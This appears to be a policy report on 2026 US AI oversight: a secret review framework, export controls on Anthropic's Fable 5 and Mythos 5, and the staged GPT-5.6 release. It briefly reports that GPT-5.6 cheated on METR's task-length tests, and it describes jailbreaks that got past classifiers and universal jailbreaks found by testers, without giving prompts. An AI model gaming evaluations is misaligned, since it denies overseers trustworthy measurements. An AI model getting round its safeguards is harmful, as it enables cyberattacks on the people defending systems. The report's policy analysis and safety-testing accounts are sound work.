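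The next day White House staff went through the text with invited companies. Forlini reported that attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that smaller and open-source companies were generally left out. Both accounts can be true, but a small developer without an invitation could not read rules that might apply to its next model.

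Outsiders know about the framework's text only from anonymous sources, who told Axios that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The sources found no clear definition of either term. The secret benchmark may supply one, but that helps only companies that officials have told the threshold. The reviewers are to come from several parts of the administration, with no single office in charge, so a developer that gets conflicting answers from two reviewers may not know which to believe.

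The framework excludes open models and expressly does not restrict them after release. The exemption has practical reasons. A voluntary American scheme could hardly bind Alibaba or DeepSeek, and restricting weights already on thousands of computers achieves little. But if an American company were about to publish the weights of a model near the frontier, a month of government testing beforehand would be more useful than it is for a model the developer can switch off.

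Developers of open models had mixed reactions to being left out. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some expected customers to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Others noted that the exemption spares companies an obstacle while they try to catch up. Some firms did not know whether they could submit an open model voluntarily.

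During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. The precaution makes sense because the Congressional Research Service had warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would create a target for attackers. The sources also said that "employees" would have limited access, but did not make clear whose. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the review would limit how a laboratory uses an unreleased model internally, which rules about releases normally don't cover. It could also make it harder for the developer's engineers to fix faults while officials look for them.

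Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to launch as possible. This lets reviewers test nearly the same model that people will use, and avoid the problem UK AISI had when it tested an early version of Mythos Preview. But any delay then holds up a finished product.

### Who does the testing

Before the order, CAISI was already testing frontier models for the government. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Executive Gov. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards so that it could measure the models' capabilities, and its agreements with them allowed classified tests. The order does not mention CAISI, and it gives NIST, CAISI's parent institute, only a consulting role in section 3.

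CAISI's leadership was unstable before Trump signed the order. In April the White House asked the new director, Collin Burns, to resign within days of his appointment. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. Some suspicion was fair, since he would have been judging his former employer's models, but he could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic, and almost anyone who has built a frontier model has worked for one of a handful of companies. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

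In the week after the signing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, CAISI kept evaluating models internally, and some officials complained that the order had given a new group work it was already doing. OpenAI lobbied the administration to preserve CAISI's power. Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross on June 26 about the halt in publication, and Senator Budd's office (2026) argued that publishing CAISI's research helps the companies that build models and benchmarks.

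In the autumn, the centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported on October 12 that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The same report states that CAISSI has a role in the review framework but does not describe that role.

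By November CAISSI still had no permanent head and was not publishing. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

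The complaint that the government lacks expertise is only partly right. CAISI's staff had relevant experience, and the NSA, which spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, surely understands cyberattacks. But the government removed one director for having worked at a frontier laboratory, lost the next, and stopped outsiders from checking the centre's work. The Federation of American Scientists suggests bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. These centres would assess models, and officials would still make the final decision. This would take longer, but it would give the NSA a competent second opinion.

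### Secret tests and public thresholds

Defenders of secrecy can cite the need to keep test questions out of training data and hacking methods away from attackers. They can also argue that the science is too immature for there to be much to publish. A Semafor columnist takes this view, comparing AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and research. He thinks the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. He still concedes that a secret process does not inspire confidence.

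These are weak reasons to hide how long a review takes or who can appeal. If the science is immature, outside researchers have more errors to find. If the main purpose is to give the government early use of new cyber capabilities, developers and the public have reason to want to know, because such a review could succeed without making a model any safer.

De Mooy replies that a threshold can be public even if the tests are secret. She notes that American export controls have long worked this way, with the government publishing figures for encryption key lengths and computer performance but keeping its assessment methods classified. Likewise, an AI developer could check its model against a public threshold for computing power or capability while the NSA kept its own tests secret.

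The comparison is inexact because a model's hacking ability, unlike the length of an encryption key, can't be known before someone tests the product. Thresholds for training computation, which governments have set at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, avoid that problem. But De Mooy acknowledges that developers can structure their training to stay below a threshold, and that later adjustments can make a model more capable without crossing it. She would use the threshold only to decide which models to examine, combine it with direct tests of dangerous capabilities, and let officials update it.

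A capability threshold public enough to be useful seems possible. UK AISI has published an outline of its simulated corporate network, along with the models' results. A rule could cover any model that takes over a network of that difficulty without human help, while the NSA keeps the design of its own network secret. Some developers might then keep a model just below the threshold. But in a voluntary scheme, a developer can avoid review without cheating on the test, by declining to take part.

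A coalition of 28 organisations wrote to Trump on September 9, urging him to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. The signatories ranged from the free-market Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute to the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for national security, but insisted on seeing the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models, and that Congress needed to read it before writing its own rules.

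The demand is modest, and the concession about secrecy makes it hard to rebut with the arguments about gaming and hacking. But publishing the framework would not by itself supply a pass mark, because if the framework resembles the order, it might not contain one.

### The framework in use

OpenAI has used the process at least once. In early September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the experience "productive". Astra was the first model OpenAI had designated as having a critical level of cyber capability, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. Altman stressed that the review was not mandatory, "but we of course did it". He did not say what the officials tested or what they would have done if they had disliked the results. Google also gave the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, but announced this in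 July, before the framework was complete.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. Outsiders therefore can't count the models officials have examined or work out how long the reviews took. A developer preparing its first submission also can't learn from earlier cases.

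By early December the White House had neither published the framework nor announced any revision to it since August. In October Scott Kupor, vice chair of a new White House task force on AI, said the group was considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims for itself. "We're not just going to sit around and wait," he said in an interview, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. On December 3 the administration announced dates for auditors and internal controls, but these belong to the separate voluntary accord and set no time limit for reviewing a model.

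## The export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Executive Order 14409 was issued, the Commerce Department used an older power, export control, to force two new Anthropic models off the market. It lifted the controls 18 days later. Officials did not publish a test that the models had failed or passed, either when they imposed the controls or when they lifted them.

### June 9 to July 1

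Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added strict classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the model's answer when a request looks like hacking. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Fable 5's classifiers were almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model's.

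A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that government officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved its deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If that anonymous source is right, the approval lasted three days.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On Friday, June 12, officials called Anthropic. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source familiar with the calls says the company dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic says the callers gave no details and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that it never refused to fix anything. David Sacks, the former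 White House adviser, says Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence for any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, to use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer running a script to detect the shutoff, lost access to Fable 5 at 9:59 p.m.

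More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter dated June 14 asking the government to lift the restrictions and commit to a new way of assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Anthropic's engineers met officials in Washington the next day.

On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter that allowed access to Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted the people on the list more than the classifiers. But it also suggests that the first letter was too broad, because defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks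 even though the reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on July 1. Only a set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it was still discussing with the government which other Glasswing partners could have the model.

### How a letter can require a licence

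Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the department privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect at once, with no draft rule or public comment. According to Just Security, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review of the Anthropic letter and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but they do not have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement. This lets the bureau act quickly in an emergency, but it also means that an official's mistake may go unchallenged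 until the company has already shut down its product.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

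The regulation names particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country, so even a Canadian programmer needed a licence because of concerns about Russian spies. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concerns some basis. A ban limited to users in China would also be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in Denmark. The letter's critics tend not to address this practical argument for a broad order.

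### Remote access as an export

In an ordinary export, something leaves the country, such as a chip or source code. Under the rules, a company also makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. A Fable 5 user receives no such technology in the usual sense, because the model's weights stay on the servers where it runs and the user sends a question and gets an answer.

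The bureau itself had concluded, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely without receiving the underlying technology or source code was not an export and fell outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export control. This suggests that lawmakers did not think the bureau already had that power.

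The department's best argument may be based on distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. If answers can transfer a model's abilities abroad, then access looks more like a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, but the rules expressly do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is persuasive, though distillation is probably a more practical threat than reconstructing source code.

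Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another legal basis. The rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify even if the model does not. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop them. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could.

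The weights are a much easier case, because they are the technology. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on the weights alone would instead have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers. The company might have needed some of those researchers to repair the safeguards.

### What the bypass showed

Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Sacks wrote that the workaround enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

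Anthropic describes a much smaller problem, in which the technique got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

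If Anthropic is right, attackers could have used Kimi K2.7 to get everything in the report, so the order kept none of it from them. But if the officials are right, anyone with the technique had something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell to the public.

Outsiders cannot settle this, because neither side has published the Amazon report. There is only Anthropic's word that the report's results were modest, that the weaker models succeeded and that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Amazon does not discuss its security advice to governments. There is even less public evidence for the officials' version, which comes from anonymous briefings and from Sacks. When a member of Congress asked whether the decision had followed a call from Amazon's chief executive, Kessler replied that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks.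 Pressed on whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which officials had told earlier in June to stop publishing its assessments.

Anthropic's account is the more credible of the two because it names the models and because Amazon, which helped review the evidence, could tell if the comparison were false. However, the tests Anthropic describes cover only the flaws in the report. A technique that reveals simple flaws when researchers ask for them might reveal harder ones with more effort, and Anthropic reports no results from testing this.

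### What standard the order implied

On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what standard he had applied. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), has twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had evaluated them all in the same way. The members also asked what would persuade the department to lift the restriction, how long that would take and who would decide.

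According to Anthropic, the letter it received gave no specific details of the security concern, so anyone looking for a standard has to infer one. No model could meet the simplest candidate, which is that nobody should be able to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic had warned at the launch that making a model impervious to jailbreaks was probably impossible. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof, published that June, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, who works for NIST, part of Lutnick's department.

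Such a proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how hard it is to find, which a standard could measure. The research nonprofit FAR.AI tried to measure this in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ran the same automated attacks against four frontier models and estimated the cost to an attacker of finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would likely cost more than $14,000. It did find universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each for under $300.

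FAR.AI published this four weeks after Fable 5 returned with an extra classifier, so it probably tested a better-protected version than the one Lutnick restricted. It also warns that its result does not certify safety. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's testing, to help with cyberattacks. A $14,000 cost would deter a casual attacker but not a military intelligence service, the danger Lutnick named in his letter.

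A rule based only on the strength of safeguards would have applied to Grok and Gemini well before Fable 5. Commerce could fairly answer that a more capable model needs stronger safeguards because bypassing them does more damage. That standard would be sensible, but applying it requires knowing how much of the model's ability a bypass releases, and officials published nothing about that.

Officials may also have been judging the company's conduct. The official who spoke to Fox Business complained mostly of "recklessness" and lost trust, and people in three parts of the administration felt that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply. A regulator has good reason to care how quickly a developer responds to a warning. But a developer can only respond well if it knows what the warning is about, and Anthropic's side says the first call left this out.

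Judging conduct also leaves the most room for officials to act on grudges. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. But the quick settlement is some evidence that the order was not simply a vendetta.

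Anthropic did not object to the power itself. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### What changed before June 30

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is told and the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead.

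The figure applies to one technique and does not show how well the classifier works against others. Attackers can also try that technique repeatedly. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded and attempts were independent, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, which makes repeated attempts riskier for the attacker.

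The change made Fable 5 less useful to legitimate users. Anthropic already set its classifiers to block some requests that it thought were probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin, and it had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The new classifier flags harmless requests even more often during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, the reported technique had only gotten past blocks on requests within the margin. If so, the government obtained a stricter filter against something that was never very dangerous.

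CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic writes that the researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI has not said this itself. Resilient Cyber also credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, which Anthropic's text does not support. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, it is harder to explain why the department needed to restrict the model.

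Anthropic also promised to give designated officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to lend the officials technical staff during testing. It will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks, set aside computing power and teams for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

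Nobody outside the talks can tell which of these changes mattered. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear what had persuaded officials, and neither side immediately answered the outlet's questions. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which is hard to reconcile with the White House's position that it does not approve models. He did not explain in the statement how another developer could get approval.

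### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. The scale scores each jailbreak on four axes. Anthropic argued that developers and governments had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was, so neither knew when to act.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
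|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single flaw | Many distinct offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI models an attack takes | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works in one or two tries |
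| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public |

The total score falls into one of five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each band is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result if the total understates the danger, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as an example of CJS-4, and a simple database attack found in common tutorials as an example of CJS-0.

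Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is automatically rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing from the model's output.

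The scale would have helped in June by making clear which fact the two sides disagreed about. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so it would presumably have been rated CJS-0. On the officials' evidence, it gave attackers much of Mythos 5's capability and belonged near the top of the scale. Someone would still have had to run tests to check, but an independent laboratory with access to the report could probably have done so in days.

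When jailbreaks are compared with existing tools, each new one scores lower as capable models spread, because it adds less, even while the total danger rises. Two careless developers could each cite the other's model as proof that a jailbreak of their own hardly mattered. The comparison is right for deciding whether withdrawing one model would help, but it is of little use for judging whether the whole market has become too dangerous.

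The last two axes measure how convenient a jailbreak is for the attacker. Convenience matters to ordinary criminals, who tend to look for something easy. But a foreign intelligence service can have specialists work on a jailbreak for months, so low scores on those axes are little evidence that it would be deterred. Assessors could raise the band to allow for this, but the draft does not require them to.

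The scale also doesn't specify which band would justify taking a model off the market, or how long a developer has to fix the problem. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures immediately for the most severe class, but that promise covers only its own behaviour. Resilient Cyber adds that the scale doesn't account for where a model is used. Jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is a much smaller problem than jailbreaking an agent that can change a company's live systems, even if the technique is the same.

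A government that turned CJS bands directly into release decisions would repeat a mistake made in software security. CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, gave the field a common vocabulary, but federal agencies also used it to set repair deadlines. The score did not account for whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or could even reach the affected system, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA eventually replaced it for setting deadlines.

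Who wrote the scale also matters. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes Anthropic as trying to write rules for the whole industry. The scale's most heavily weighted axis matches the defence Anthropic had used weeks earlier, that other models could do the same. The axis is still sensible. Anthropic also does not control the scale alone, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft it, though they sell AI too. Resilient Cyber would rather have the scale maintained by an independent security body such as OWASP, which is already developing a scoring system for AI flaws. At a minimum, a company should not decide the score for its own model.

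In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, issued version 1.0 of a very similar system. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that it has nearly the same four axes, graded from zero to three, and also compares each jailbreak with existing tools. Almost six months after the order, this proposed industry standard is still a draft. The group is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the system before then.

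### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American startup that makes software for litigators, sued the government in Washington on June 23. It had built its product around Fable 5 and employs Canadian developers in Canada. In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, the company calls the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", arguing that a small firm cannot recover the ground it loses while a model is unavailable. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, also feared the precedent and asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

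Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which a separate law on emergency economic powers protects from some government controls. Its strongest argument was probably that a person who types a question and reads the answer has not received an export.

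No judge ruled on Legion's claims. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, and Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on July 7 that the company had voluntarily dropped its claims. Ending the controls had removed the immediate harm and most of Legion's reason to continue the suit.

The bureau still claims the power it used in its letter to Anthropic. In his July testimony, Kessler pointed to the June executive order as the path for developers to follow. He added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't. The next developer to receive such a letter would have to bring its own lawsuit to find out whether the letter is legal.

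## The government-approved release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, though it never received a letter like the one Anthropic got. It had planned to release the model to everyone on June 26, 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. Instead, about 20 organisations got access that day, and the public got it on July 9.

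### The request

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the request. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

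Nobody defined the term "Mythos-like". On June 22, OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cybersecurity model that rivals Mythos according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). OpenAI met far less political resistance than Anthropic had. Mowshowitz guessed on thezvi that GPT-5.6 would be good but not especially similar to Mythos. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, scored about the same as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text.

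OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. The company knew it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect to need government approval for each customer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which summarises reporting by The Information, adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned him not to go ahead without agreement from more agencies, even though OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials.

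Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that customers got access through a process in which OpenAI sent names to the government and the government gave feedback. OpenAI's announcement did not name the customers. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 After US Scrutiny* describes them as trusted partners based in the United States. Without the names or any published criteria, outsiders could not tell whether officials had favoured companies that defend important systems or companies they already knew.

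OpenAI executives said at a launch-day briefing that the voluntary framework promised in the June executive order did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Officials were therefore reviewing the model before they had finished writing the review process.

### What OpenAI said for and against the process

OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company cooperated because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks, and because it wanted to help design a process that would work for later models.

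The same announcement presents the phased release as a safety measure, because benchmarks can't capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. But in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning open access that day. The company probably did see some benefit in a trial period, but it would not have chosen this one.

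Altman was much more positive about the review on July 9, after the model was released. According to Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*, he told CNBC that "the government's technical capability was impressive to me" and that people become uncomfortable very quickly if a company can't be confident in its safety claims. The Indonesian news site JawaPos.com, in *Sam Altman Ungkap OpenAI Ubah Strategi Peluncuran AI Setelah Negosiasi* (2026), reports that he said government review is good as long as it is understandable, fair and fast. Altman had more models to submit and good reason to flatter the people who would review them, so OpenAI's objections in June, when it was still waiting for an answer, are better evidence of what it thought.

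### Two weeks of testing

CAISI tested the model for the government, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were also involved. Altman said that when officials found something, OpenAI either fixed it or argued that the behaviour was desirable. He said this led to "many changes" but gave no details, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

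Two versions of OpenAI's system card, a report on a model's safety tests, offer some clues. OpenAI published the first on the day of the limited launch and the second on the day of the general release. The second, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), describes "a more conservative approach" in which Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those of earlier models. Users can easily retry a blocked request on a weaker model. OpenAI also announced further steps to keep high-risk organisations and countries away from its most capable cyber tools. Lutnick had given similar reasons for restricting Anthropic's models, so officials may well have asked for these steps.

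The earlier version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), includes none of these points. But the "ten times" figure compares Sol with older models, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of the increase came after June 26. Both versions report the share of dangerous cyber examples in a test set that OpenAI's monitoring system caught, and it barely changed, from 81.6% in June to 80.6% in July. The changes may have improved something that this test doesn't measure, such as resistance to new jailbreaks.

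The July card adds a section on UK AISI's attempts to break the safeguards. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours. Some allowed the model to work through long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, apparently without any loss of skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. Its testers had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks, since they could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations.

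Outside groups also tested the model. It took over UK AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, in seven of ten attempts, one more than the newer version of Mythos Preview. It did not complete a similar simulation with antivirus software on every machine. The security firm Irregular found it about as good at attacking as GPT-5.5, or slightly better, and weak against well-defended targets. METR tried to estimate the length of software task the model could complete, but the model cheated so often that METR did not trust the result. Officials could not have used that result to apply a standard with a pass mark for task length.

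The GPT-5.6 system card has no section on CAISI's cyber tests, although OpenAI included one in the card for GPT-5.5. Officials ordered a halt in publication in June, which may explain the omission. People outside the talks can read the British testers' findings but not the results that American officials acted on.

This makes the approval difficult to compare with the order against Fable 5. Forkast argues that the jailbreaks UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 were potentially more severe than the one that led officials to restrict Anthropic's model. That seems true if Anthropic's account is right, because the technique Amazon reported had exposed only a few flaws that weaker models could also find. Officials may have had a good reason to treat the two models differently. For example, they might have judged that a jailbroken Sol was less dangerous than a jailbroken Fable 5. If so, they could have said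 this without revealing how the jailbreaks worked.

### Why Ball expected the answer to be no

Ball wrote *What Should Be Done* just as the restrictions on GPT-5.6 became public. He was about to join OpenAI, so he was attacking a policy that was delaying his future employer's product. But he had criticised the June order on similar grounds before it affected OpenAI, and readers can check his reasoning without trusting his motives.

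He complained that officials themselves did not know what a model as capable as Mythos would need for release. They could not safely say yes, so he predicted that the government would answer "no" whenever a laboratory asked to release such a model, until some standard gave officials a sense that the models were safe.

He doesn't explain why ignorance should lead to refusal, but the likely reason is that officials can expect blame if a model they approved helps in a disaster. If they refuse a harmless model, the people it would have benefited may never know.

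Officials could avoid this problem by writing a standard, but Ball doubted that they could write a good one. He cited the government's lack of frontier AI experience and reports that CAISI's staff had been under a stop-work order for much of the time since Mythos appeared. He also saw no timeline for finishing a standard. That last criticism is only partly fair, since the framework was due on August 1, though it did not have to include a pass mark.

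Ball wrote that the models were changing so quickly that even a standard published the next day might be irrelevant by September. A careful standard would therefore come too late, and a quick one would be poor and soon out of date. In the meantime, the government would refuse to approve releases.

### The approval came anyway

Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for general release by July 7. There was no published standard on either date. These approvals showed that Ball's prediction was wrong. Fable 5 is the better counterexample because it shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, whereas people could reasonably dispute whether GPT-5.6 was as capable as Mythos.

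Ball seems to have underestimated the pressure on officials to approve. OpenAI's chief executive could speak directly to cabinet members, the administration wanted American companies to stay ahead of China's, and a long ban on the best American models would have been embarrassing. Ball could reply that officials and companies may have worked out a private standard during the talks, but he had expected officials to struggle to produce any standard, and a private one would not help companies outside the talks.

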